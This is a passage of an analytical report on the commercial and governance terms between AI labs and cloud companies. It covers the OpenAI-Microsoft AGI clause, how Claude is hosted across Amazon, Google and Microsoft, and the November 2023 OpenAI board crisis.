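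Using the clause would have been much harder. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the definition was neither concrete nor easy to observe, a weakness Google researchers had identified in 2023. Many jobs are hard to put an economic value on. It is also hard to know whether a system outperforms people at them before anyone has deployed it, and legal or ethical limits may delay deployment for years.

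The two chief executives did not agree on what would count as AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2025 that AGI was within sight. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such talk as hype and proposed a different test, which was world economic output growing by 10 percent a year. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter years before it raised growth that much.

Declaring AGI would almost certainly have led to a lawsuit. US contract law generally requires a company to use its discretion in good faith, and OpenAI stood to gain a great deal from finding that it had reached AGI. Microsoft could have argued that the board was trying to escape an expensive contract. OpenAI could have kept the new model to itself during the case, but it would still have needed computing power, and until January 2025 Microsoft was its exclusive cloud supplier. It would also have needed new money. The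 Daily Star puts the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $700 billion for 2026, and OpenAI would have been badly placed to keep up with that after cutting off its largest investor.

OpenAI could also limit what Microsoft received without declaring AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired from Inflection, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations. Microsoft's teams struggled to understand OpenAI's chain-of-thought techniques, in which a model works through a problem in intermediate steps, because OpenAI was selective about what it shared. A lab that explains its methods slowly and incompletely keeps some of its advantage, though it may well be in breach of contract.

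The clause was therefore a weak safeguard, though it was useful in negotiations. A term that a board can trade away protects the mission only as long as the board values it more than what the partner offers for it. In October 2025, OpenAI gave up most of the clause in return for Microsoft's support of the restructuring.

### The panel of experts

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. Microsoft could no longer lose rights by the decision of OpenAI's board alone. The announcement gave Microsoft no power to start the process, so the panel could only review a declaration that OpenAI had already made.

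The companies did not name the experts or explain who would choose them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was also unclear which definition of AGI the experts would use. OpenAI's leaders were meanwhile moving away from a single threshold. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, Altman described AGI as "this process over a number of years" and preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A panel ruling on a contract needs a criterion for deciding whether AGI has been reached, though treating it as a gradual process may be a sensible way to think about the technology.

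The larger change was that Microsoft's rights now covered models and products built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which neither company defined. Even if OpenAI declared AGI and every expert agreed, Microsoft could still use the resulting model until the end of 2032. The October agreement thus ended the power of OpenAI's board to withhold AGI from Microsoft, six months before commentators said the clause was dead.

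Several other terms still depended on AGI. Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, would last until AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. A panel's decision on whether AGI had been reached would therefore have affected billions of dollars.

As late as 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. According to GeekWire, Altman told CNBC the same day that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached".

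That remark left room for deals that pay out when OpenAI reaches AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment depended on either an AGI milestone or a stock-market listing. The final filing names a listing as one trigger, but Amazon and OpenAI redacted the second. If the redacted trigger is AGI, Amazon would have to invest whatever remained of the $35 billion within five business days of OpenAI reaching it, whereas Microsoft would have lost its rights under its original clause.

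### What remains after April 2026

The April 2026 amendment removed most of the terms that still depended on AGI. No exclusivity remained that reaching AGI could end, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the words Microsoft and OpenAI both published.

Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was over. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone, and Directions on Microsoft reads the revenue-share wording the same way. They are right about the terms that mattered most commercially, but the phrase applies only to revenue-share payments, and the companies did not mention the panel.

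October's terms on research methods, safety guardrails and the computing limits for Microsoft's own AGI work also referred to AGI, and the April announcement does not address them. If they survive, as the word "amendment" suggests, the panel's one clear remaining job is to decide whether Microsoft's access to research methods ends before the end of 2030. But the full contract may abolish the panel or change Microsoft's research rights in an unannounced way, and no published term confirms that the panel still has a role.

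### One declaration under three sets of terms

Suppose OpenAI's board declares its newest model to be AGI in January 2028. Suppose also that each version of the agreement is still in force then, and that the panel, where the terms provide for one, agrees immediately.

| What is at stake for Microsoft | 2019 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model | No rights | Licence through 2032, with safety guardrails | Licence through 2032, probably with the same guardrails |
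| Earlier models | Keeps its existing licence | Licence through 2032 | Licence through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | None over the new model | Ends | Already ended in April 2026 |
| Confidential research methods | No rights to AGI technology | Rights end in January 2028 | Rights end in January 2028 if the October rule survives |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Nothing from the new model | End in January 2028, apart from any sums already owed | Continue through 2030, up to the cap |

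Under the 2019 terms, the outcome depends on whether a court upholds the declaration. Under the 2023 profit test, Microsoft could also defend itself by refusing to approve the board's method of forecasting profits. Under the October 2025 terms, the panel might take months or disagree with the board, and Microsoft would keep its research rights and revenue share until the panel confirmed the declaration.

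*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. If OpenAI took in $100 billion during 2028, Microsoft would receive nothing from that year's sales under the October terms and up to $20 billion under the April terms. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the reported cap of $38 billion after $190 billion of revenue, though the companies have not announced when they began counting toward it.

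The April terms leave OpenAI's board with little financial reason to declare AGI, but secrecy might still give it one. If October's research terms still apply, a verified declaration in January 2028 could let OpenAI withhold its methods and internal-only models almost three years earlier than it otherwise could.

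## Hosting and selling a lab's models: Anthropic's cloud deals

The public parts of Anthropic's cloud deals mostly concern selling Claude to the cloud companies' customers, whereas Microsoft bargained for the right to build its own products from OpenAI's technology. A business that already rents computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude to its existing account and pay for it on the same bill. When it signed a new agreement with Amazon in April 2026, Anthropic said more than 100,000 customers were running Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's model service.

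A cloud company can run a lab's model and sell access to it, or the lab can run the model while the cloud company handles sign-in and billing. Customers may hardly notice the difference, because their requests and the answers they get are much the same either way. But it matters a great deal in a dispute between the two companies, because the one running the model can keep it going or switch it off.

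### When Amazon or Google runs Claude

When a hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock to summarise patients' notes, its software signs each request with the hospital's Amazon credentials and sends it to an address on Amazon's network. Amazon checks the hospital's permissions and quota, passes the text to machines running Claude, returns the summary and adds the charge to the hospital's bill. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), manages those machines, and Anthropic's staff have no access to them, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

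AWS promises on its product page *Claude Platform* that when customers use Claude through Bedrock, AWS processes their data, including any patients' notes, and does not share it with Anthropic. AWS is therefore the only "data processor", the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Hospitals and government agencies often need that assurance before they can buy.

A machine cannot run a model without its weights, so a working copy of Claude must be on machines that Amazon manages. To protect the weights from theft, including by its own staff, a cloud company can keep them encrypted until they reach the chips and stop staff from logging in to the machines. A careful lab would ask for both. These measures do not let the lab turn the model off unless it also holds the encryption keys. Without the keys, Anthropic would have to rely on Amazon to withdraw a model from Bedrock.

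Amazon also makes many of the commercial decisions. It bills for Claude on Bedrock as one of its own services, sets customers' quotas, and decides which customers can use each model.

Google runs Claude in much the same way on "Google managed", the older of its two Claude services. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates the service, handles the data, bills customers and sets the quotas. Google also publishes the prices, and charges 10 percent more to keep requests in a particular region. Google Cloud describes inference as the hardest layer to control, because prompts, answers and intermediate results all pass through it.

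Google sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it hosts, and these can differ from Anthropic's. An old version of Claude could therefore stay available on Google's cloud after Anthropic had retired it from its own service. The models on Google's service include Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic marks as deprecated, the stage before retirement.

If either company had a dispute with Anthropic, it could keep running the current models without Anthropic's daily help, though it might not have the legal right to. Anthropic's board could refuse to supply the next model, at the risk of a lawsuit if the contract promised that model.

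The partner would also lack part of the product, because Anthropic's newer tools for agents need more than the model. For example, code execution lets Claude run programs in a sealed environment that Anthropic operates, and Agent Skills use that environment to produce spreadsheets and presentations. Neither is available on Bedrock or on the Google-managed service. As customers depend more on tools like these, the weights alone replace less of what they were buying.

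### When Anthropic runs Claude itself

Amazon also sells Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic announced in the April agreement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS checks customers' identities, controls their access and bills them, while Anthropic runs the model. AWS calls the arrangement "a commercial integration for billing and access".

Prices are the same as on Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic sets the usage limits. Customers accept terms from both Anthropic and AWS. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for prompts and answers, whereas AWS lists both companies as processors. These descriptions are compatible because Anthropic says AWS handles the billing and identity records.

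AWS customers who choose this service send their data outside AWS's area of responsibility, but not necessarily outside its data centers. Anthropic calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider, so a request might end up on chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon.

Amazon could close this sales channel in a dispute, but the channel itself doesn't give Amazon a copy of Claude to sell. Anthropic could keep serving the same customers directly, although they would have to open new accounts.

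Google has a similar arrangement. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced the general release of an Anthropic-managed service on 23 October. The service runs on Google's cloud and Google handles the billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Anthropic is the data processor, according to 金融界's *谷歌云开放Anthropic托管Claude部署选项，企业可在模型发布首日使用最新版* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Google could cut off the machines that run the model, but it does not operate the model itself.

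Microsoft offers Claude through Foundry, Azure's catalogue of models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* shows that Anthropic operates both hosting options. One runs on Azure's machines and offers only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. The other runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure and offers every Claude model in Foundry, including the Fable and Mythos models. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic runs inference, processes the data and guarantees the level of service. Anthropic is also the seller, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation, though the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill.

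Amazon and Google, by contrast, run Fable 5.1 themselves. Anthropic might trust them more, but the difference could also be due to engineering or to which chips were ready.

A lab that keeps control of inference can lose sales. InfoQ (2026) quoted Gregor Beuster, an engineer, who expected Anthropic's role as operator to annoy large German companies. He wrote that OpenAI's models on Azure are much easier to get approved because Microsoft runs them itself and the data stays within Azure.

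| Route | Who runs inference | Where the model runs | Who handles prompts | Who bills the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Machines Amazon manages | Amazon | Amazon, as its own service |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic | Amazon, at Anthropic's prices |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google Cloud | Google | Google, at the prices it publishes |
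| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Anthropic | Google |
| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure | Anthropic, on Azure's machines | Microsoft, with Anthropic as the seller |
| Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic | Microsoft, with Anthropic as the seller |

Customers can move between some of these routes without much programming. To switch from Anthropic's managed service on Google Cloud to Google's own, a developer changes the code that connects to the service and checks the model names and feature availability. Most of the requests stay the same. This limits either company's ability to lock in customers.

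Legal requirements are harder to get around. The hospital could not simply move from Bedrock to the Claude Platform on AWS, because Anthropic's programme for complying with US health privacy law does not cover that service.

### What else the partners may do with the weights

The customer documentation for these services states who runs Claude but not whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft may use the weights for anything else. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement lists no separate licence or hosting agreement. The terms could be in a redacted commercial agreement or a contract that Anthropic did not file.

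The FTC study comes closer to an answer, since two of the three partnerships it examined were Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff reported that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to intellectual property related to the labs' models, which the companies might use to build competing models. But staff also said that a given term might not apply to every partnership. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI fits the description, so the finding could be true even if Amazon and Google had no comparable right.

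A cloud company can also learn about a model without a licence to its weights. FTC staff found plans for cloud companies and labs to jointly develop chips suited to the labs' models. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. To make such chips work well, engineers need to know the sizes of a model's parts and how data moves between them, so Amazon's chip designers probably know a good deal about how Claude is built.

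Microsoft's partnership with Anthropic began in late 2025, after the study. Anthropic runs Claude on both Foundry options, so Microsoft does not need a licence to the weights to sell it. The weights of the Azure-hosted models must still be on Microsoft's machines while the models run, so their protection depends on Anthropic's control of the software and on what the contract forbids.

### Parity clauses

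A parity clause requires a lab to offer its models on a partner's platform as early as on its own, and in as good a form. Cloud companies reasonably want one because they build the service, train salespeople and recommend the model to their customers, and much of that effort would be wasted if the lab offered its best model only on its own platform for six months.

FTC staff found that at least one lab was under a strict version of this duty and could not release a model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it.

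A lab under such a clause might finish a model on 1 March, but its partner might need six weeks to adapt it to the partner's chips and test the service. The lab could not start selling the model until mid-April, even if a competitor released a better one in March. The lab's board would still decide whether to release the model, but the earliest date would depend on the partner's engineers. The partner could therefore put pressure on the lab by working slowly, without refusing anything.

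A deadline would reduce this risk because the lab could go ahead alone once the deadline passed. OpenAI's Azure-first rule instead makes an exception for products that Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support.

The finding dates from 2024 and does not name the lab. The strict version does not seem to apply to Anthropic today, at least for the services that Amazon and Google operate. Features usually reach the Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's own API, but reach Bedrock on Amazon's schedule. Anthropic also advertises access to every model "at launch" as an advantage of the service it manages on Google Cloud, which would be little advantage if the Google-managed service always got the models at the same time.

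There may still be a parity clause that Anthropic can satisfy in another way. Anthropic releases new models on the Claude Platform on AWS at the same time as on its own service, because it does the work itself. If a contract required only that Amazon's customers have access on release day, this would satisfy it without Anthropic having to wait for Amazon's engineers.

### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google are also large shareholders in Anthropic. In June 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon valued its holding at about $74 billion. Of that, $42.2 billion was in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), and the rest was in non-voting preferred stock. Estimates put Amazon's stake at a mid-to-high-teens percentage of the company. Google held about 14 percent, and its contract capped its stake at 15 percent. Microsoft had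 committed $5 billion.

These figures predate the public offering that Anthropic filed for in October. Under that filing, the partners' non-voting Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets even non-voting shareholders vote on charter changes that would harm the rights of their class. A partner could therefore defend the terms of its shares, but it could not use the shares to elect a director or vote down a safety policy.

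Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a partner that cannot vote its shares can sell them to someone who can. The buyer would not gain much power, however, because a company belonging to Anthropic's founders controls 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the independent trust elects a majority of the board.

Anthropic's partners have to use contracts to get what they want, such as a release schedule for Bedrock or advance notice of certain decisions, whereas an ordinary large shareholder who dislikes a company's direction can vote against its directors.

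The partners can also pay in stages. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, but $30 billion of it depends on milestones. Amazon invested $5 billion that month and may add up to $20 billion. A lab counting on another $30 billion has a strong reason to meet those milestones, regardless of who sits on its board.

Influence through contracts has some advantages for a lab, because it is limited to the written terms and ends with the agreement, while voting shares carry votes for as long as someone holds them. It is harder for outsiders to see, though, because Anthropic published the voting rights of each class of shares but redacted much of its commercial agreements.

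### OpenAI on Amazon's cloud

By April 2026 Anthropic could sell Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI could not sell its models through all three while Azure had exclusive rights to its ordinary API.

In February 2026, OpenAI let Amazon distribute its Frontier agent platform, but Azure kept its exclusive right to host stateless calls, including those that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Amazon could therefore be selling a service that ran partly on the machines of one of its largest competitors.

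The line between stateless calls and other services is hard to draw because a language model has no memory between requests. When an agent seems to remember a task, other software has stored a record of it and sends the relevant parts back to the model at each step. The customer sees an agent that keeps its memory throughout, but the same work can also be described as a series of separate requests to the model, each complete in itself. The two companies could therefore have disagreed in good faith about which kind of service Amazon was selling.

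They did not have to settle it, because Microsoft gave up exclusivity in April. That month Anthropic was still advertising Claude as the only frontier model on all three largest clouds. OpenAI's models reached Google's cloud in October, though only as a private preview, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026).

While Azure was the only outside cloud for the API, Microsoft could obstruct OpenAI's other deals just by insisting on the existing contract. No single cloud provider has that much control over the sale of Claude. If Amazon dropped Claude from Bedrock, many customers could buy it from Google or Microsoft instead, and Amazon would lose business to them.

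Selling through several clouds can also put more copies of the weights on machines that the lab does not operate. At least two outside companies, Amazon and Google, now run Claude for customers. With the Anthropic-managed services, Anthropic can still sell through these clouds but runs the model itself, which may be part of why these services appeal to it.

### Microsoft's licensed weights

Microsoft also develops its own models, under the name MAI, which now compete with the OpenAI and Anthropic models it sells. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced new MAI models on 17 November and compared them with those of Microsoft's partners. By its figures, MAI Code 2 achieves 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price.

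Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* that Microsoft is also offering companies licences to the weights of its MAI models, on condition that they run them only in Azure. A customer can adapt a model and run it in its own Azure account, but Microsoft does not publish the weights. Maldonado (2026) reports in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* that AT&T cut its costs by a factor of 50 this way.

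The customer gets more than ordinary API access, because it has a version of the model adapted to its own work. But it cannot move that version to Amazon or to its own data centre. If Microsoft raised the price of Azure, the customer would have to pay or give up the adapted model and start again with another. If Microsoft suspended the account, the licence would be useless in practice, even if the customer had complied with it.

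This makes the licence much weaker than the one Microsoft has from OpenAI. Microsoft can run OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so OpenAI cannot stop it by cutting off access to the machines. An MAI customer depends on one company for both permission to use the models and the computing power to run them. OpenAI could hardly have imposed the same condition on Microsoft in 2019, because it had no cloud of its own.

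## When staff can follow the licence: OpenAI in November 2023 and the licence-and-hire deals

In 2023 Microsoft had its own data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the people who knew how to build the next model worked for OpenAI. For a few days that November, it looked as though most of them might move to Microsoft together.

Employees who change jobs take their skills with them, but they cannot lawfully take their employer's weights, code or confidential methods. California courts will not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a lab based there, as OpenAI is, can sue to protect its secrets but cannot make its researchers stay. Researchers who leave normally have to rebuild much of what they left behind, but if their new employer already has a licence to the old lab's technology, they may be able to continue from nearly the same point.

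### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had six members. On Thursday 16 November, four of them signed a document that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, his interim replacement, according to Field (2026), *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had sent the other three a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until several other directors left (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, reproduced in a LessWrong post).

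The board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired, and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no seat on the board and no say in the decision. GeekWire reported that Murati warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told. By Friday night OpenAI's head of research had resigned too. That weekend, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave.

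On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers created a subsidiary for Altman to run, Microsoft RAI Inc., and had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft calculated that it would cost about $25 billion to take on the OpenAI team and match their pay and unvested equity, meaning shares that OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned.

Sutskever testified that the board also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive. Toner told the court that they had also discussed making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI (Lopatto, 2026). The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not describe. Microsoft might also have blocked a merger, since the 2019 terms gave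 it an effective veto.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had tried to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, and Microsoft soon extended the offer to all OpenAI staff.

On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. Within days, more than 750 of the roughly 770 employees had signed it. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, although he had signed Altman's dismissal four days earlier. Nadella told Bloomberg that Monday that "surprises are bad", and Jones (2023) took his remarks as a signal that Microsoft wanted a bigger role in OpenAI's governance.

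Altman spent much of Tuesday negotiating over a new board and asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board. He later testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

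GeekWire described Microsoft's part in these discussions as "closer to a shadow veto". Nadella said in court that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. At least one case supports him, since Summers joined the board even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had called it "too risky" to leave Altman's future in Summers's hands. But Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it" before he accepted, although Microsoft had no vote.

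### Could Microsoft have carried on alone?

While the outcome was still open, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft's customers would have nothing to worry about "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow" (Swisher, 2023, *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman*). He said Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation" and added, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He was reassuring customers and putting pressure on OpenAI's board at the same time, so he had good reason to make Microsoft's position sound strong.

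He also claimed both that Microsoft could keep serving OpenAI's existing models and that it could go on to develop new ones. The known facts support the first claim much better than the second.

Microsoft's exclusive licence let it build commercial products from OpenAI's technology, so it could almost certainly have kept its products running on OpenAI's existing models. Its right to continue the research is less clear. The licence excluded AGI, and by 2025 the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. If that bar already applied in 2023, Microsoft had no right to pursue OpenAI's central goal without OpenAI. With OpenAI gone, though, it is unclear who would have enforced the bar, except perhaps the non-profit or OpenAI's creditors.

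**Computing power** was the strongest part of the claim. Microsoft owned the machines on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. It also did much of the engineering that made them work, including what Nadella called "kernel optimizations", or improvements to the low-level programs that run on the chips. Microsoft had been diverting scarce machines from its own AI teams to OpenAI, so it would have had spare capacity if OpenAI had shut down.

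**Data.** There is little public evidence about training data, and none of the published summaries of the licence mentions it. Microsoft could have assembled a large training set itself from the web index of its search engine, Bing, and the vast amount of code on GitHub. It is less likely to have had everything OpenAI had collected by paying people to write and rate answers, or from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's privacy promises to those users might also have limited what it could share.

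**People.** Microsoft had many capable AI researchers, and its agreement let it place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI. Yet Nadella later testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported from the trial. His plan that weekend for Microsoft to spend $25 billion on hiring OpenAI's staff is even stronger evidence that it did not already have the people it needed. According to The American Bazaar, he also told the court that he had been "very worried" that OpenAI's employees would all leave, which would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft".

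Nadella's claim about new models therefore depended on OpenAI's staff accepting the job offer, and was probably true if they did. If they had instead gone to Google or scattered among start-ups, Microsoft would have had a working copy of GPT-4 but would have been far from able to build its own successor to it.

### Why the board gave way

No one seriously disputed that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. OpenAI's investors had accepted that the company's charter "always comes first", even if they lost some or all of their money (Fortune, 2023). McCauley testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The structure kept investors from outvoting the directors, but it did not protect the directors from losing the staff.

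Most of the evidence about why they reversed themselves comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, Fortune reported, but did not have to decide why they had reversed themselves. The witnesses were also not neutral. Sutskever, for example, still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

#### The board did not explain itself

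The testimony supports this explanation best. The board gave employees almost no reasons for the dismissal and gave Microsoft few more. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from the directors and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News.

The directors had prepared poorly. Toner acknowledged in court that the board had not let either Altman or Brockman give his side. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo relied heavily on screenshots from Murati, and he had not spoken to several of the people it named because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." Asked whether he had expected employees to cheer, he said no, and that he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way".

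Murati made matters worse for the board by not telling her staff that she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". McCauley said the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's account, also stresses that the board failed to persuade executives and employees.

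This explains why employees were angry and why so few defended the board. It does not fully explain why their anger was such a threat, since staff who dislike a decision usually complain but stay.

#### Employees had a lot of money at stake

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion. By the Saturday after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to take part told reporters they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Once Altman returned, the sale was going ahead again, and investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to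 Continue After Altman Returns*. It closed in February 2024 at the same valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

Employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. But if they had nowhere else to go, threatening to resign would have been an odd way to protect the sale, because they would have lost their unvested shares by resigning. Microsoft's plan to match those shares removed much of that risk. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate averages about $33 million per signatory of the letter, though individual amounts would have varied enormously. It is unclear how much employees knew about the plan when they signed.

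Money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that Saturday, and he still changed sides.

#### Microsoft offered everyone a job

Employees were already threatening to resign on Friday, and Nadella announced the offer on Sunday, so the offer did not start the revolt. But it did make the threat much easier to carry out. Hundreds of people looking for work separately would have ended up at many different companies, and some would have changed their minds. The offer let them all move to one employer and keep working together.

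Nadella said in his deposition that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to Microsoft's competitors would have been worse. Murati had a similar worry on Monday morning, when she asked him for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI.

Sutskever said in court that he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra. This is fairly direct evidence that the prospect of a mass departure changed his mind, but weaker evidence about the other three directors, who held out for longer.

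#### The licence made the offer more dangerous

Nothing in the published testimony shows that any director gave way because of Microsoft's licence. Its effect was probably indirect.

Threatening to quit is unlikely to move a board that would rather see its company fail than let the wrong person run it. At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and wanted only to keep his "hand" off AGI.

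Microsoft's position weakened that stance, because letting OpenAI fail would no longer have achieved what the directors wanted. If OpenAI collapsed and its researchers scattered, work on its most advanced models would slow down. But if they all moved to Microsoft, which already had a licence to those models and the machines to run them, the work would continue under Altman, outside the non-profit board's authority.

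SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written that week, estimated that a new start-up under Altman and Brockman would set them back by more than a year. Inside Microsoft, it put the delay at perhaps four to six months, even under less favourable assumptions. Those are an outside analyst's guesses, but it seems right that a start-up would have taken longer, since it would have had no licence and would have needed to find both money and chips.

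The explanations mostly complement each other. The board lost its staff's support by failing to explain itself, and the pending share sale gave employees another reason to want Altman back. Microsoft's offer then made their threat to leave believable, and the licence meant that leaving would have moved the research programme instead of ending it. The licence's influence is the hardest to demonstrate, because most employees might still have signed if Google had made the same offer without a licence.

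A contract can sometimes bar a partner from recruiting the other side's staff. No such term appears in the published summaries of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. Such a term would also carry legal risk, because agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers are suspect under US antitrust law unless they serve a legitimate joint project.

### Buying the licence and the team together

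In March 2024, Microsoft did to Inflection, the lab that made the chatbot Pi, much of what it had prepared to do to OpenAI four months earlier. It hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the company's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models, with about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

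In OpenAI's case, Microsoft already had the licence and would have needed only the staff. With Inflection, it had to pay for both. The licence let the former Inflection employees keep working with their old models without breaching trade secrecy. It also gave Microsoft a way to pay Inflection's investors, who would have received nothing if the staff had left without a deal. Because Microsoft did not buy the company, the deal could close quickly, though regulators in several countries later examined it and others like it.

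Amazon and Google made similar deals that summer, and the prices have since risen. Most figures in this table come from press reports that the companies did not confirm.

| Deal | Reported price | Licence | Who moved | What became of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Non-exclusive, to its models | Suleyman, Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | Kept Pi, turned to business customers and stopped competing to build frontier models |
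| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Non-exclusive, to its agent technology, its models and some data | Chief executive David Luan, other founders and many of the staff | Stayed in business with a smaller team and gave up its plan to build general-purpose models |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive, to its language models | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff | Kept its chatbot service and switched to other developers' open models |
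| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive, to some of its technology | Chief executive Varun Mohan, a co-founder and about 40 staff | The AI company Cognition bought the rest within days |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Non-exclusive, to its inference chip technology | Founder Jonathan Ross, its president and reportedly most of the staff | Kept its cloud service, under a new chief executive |

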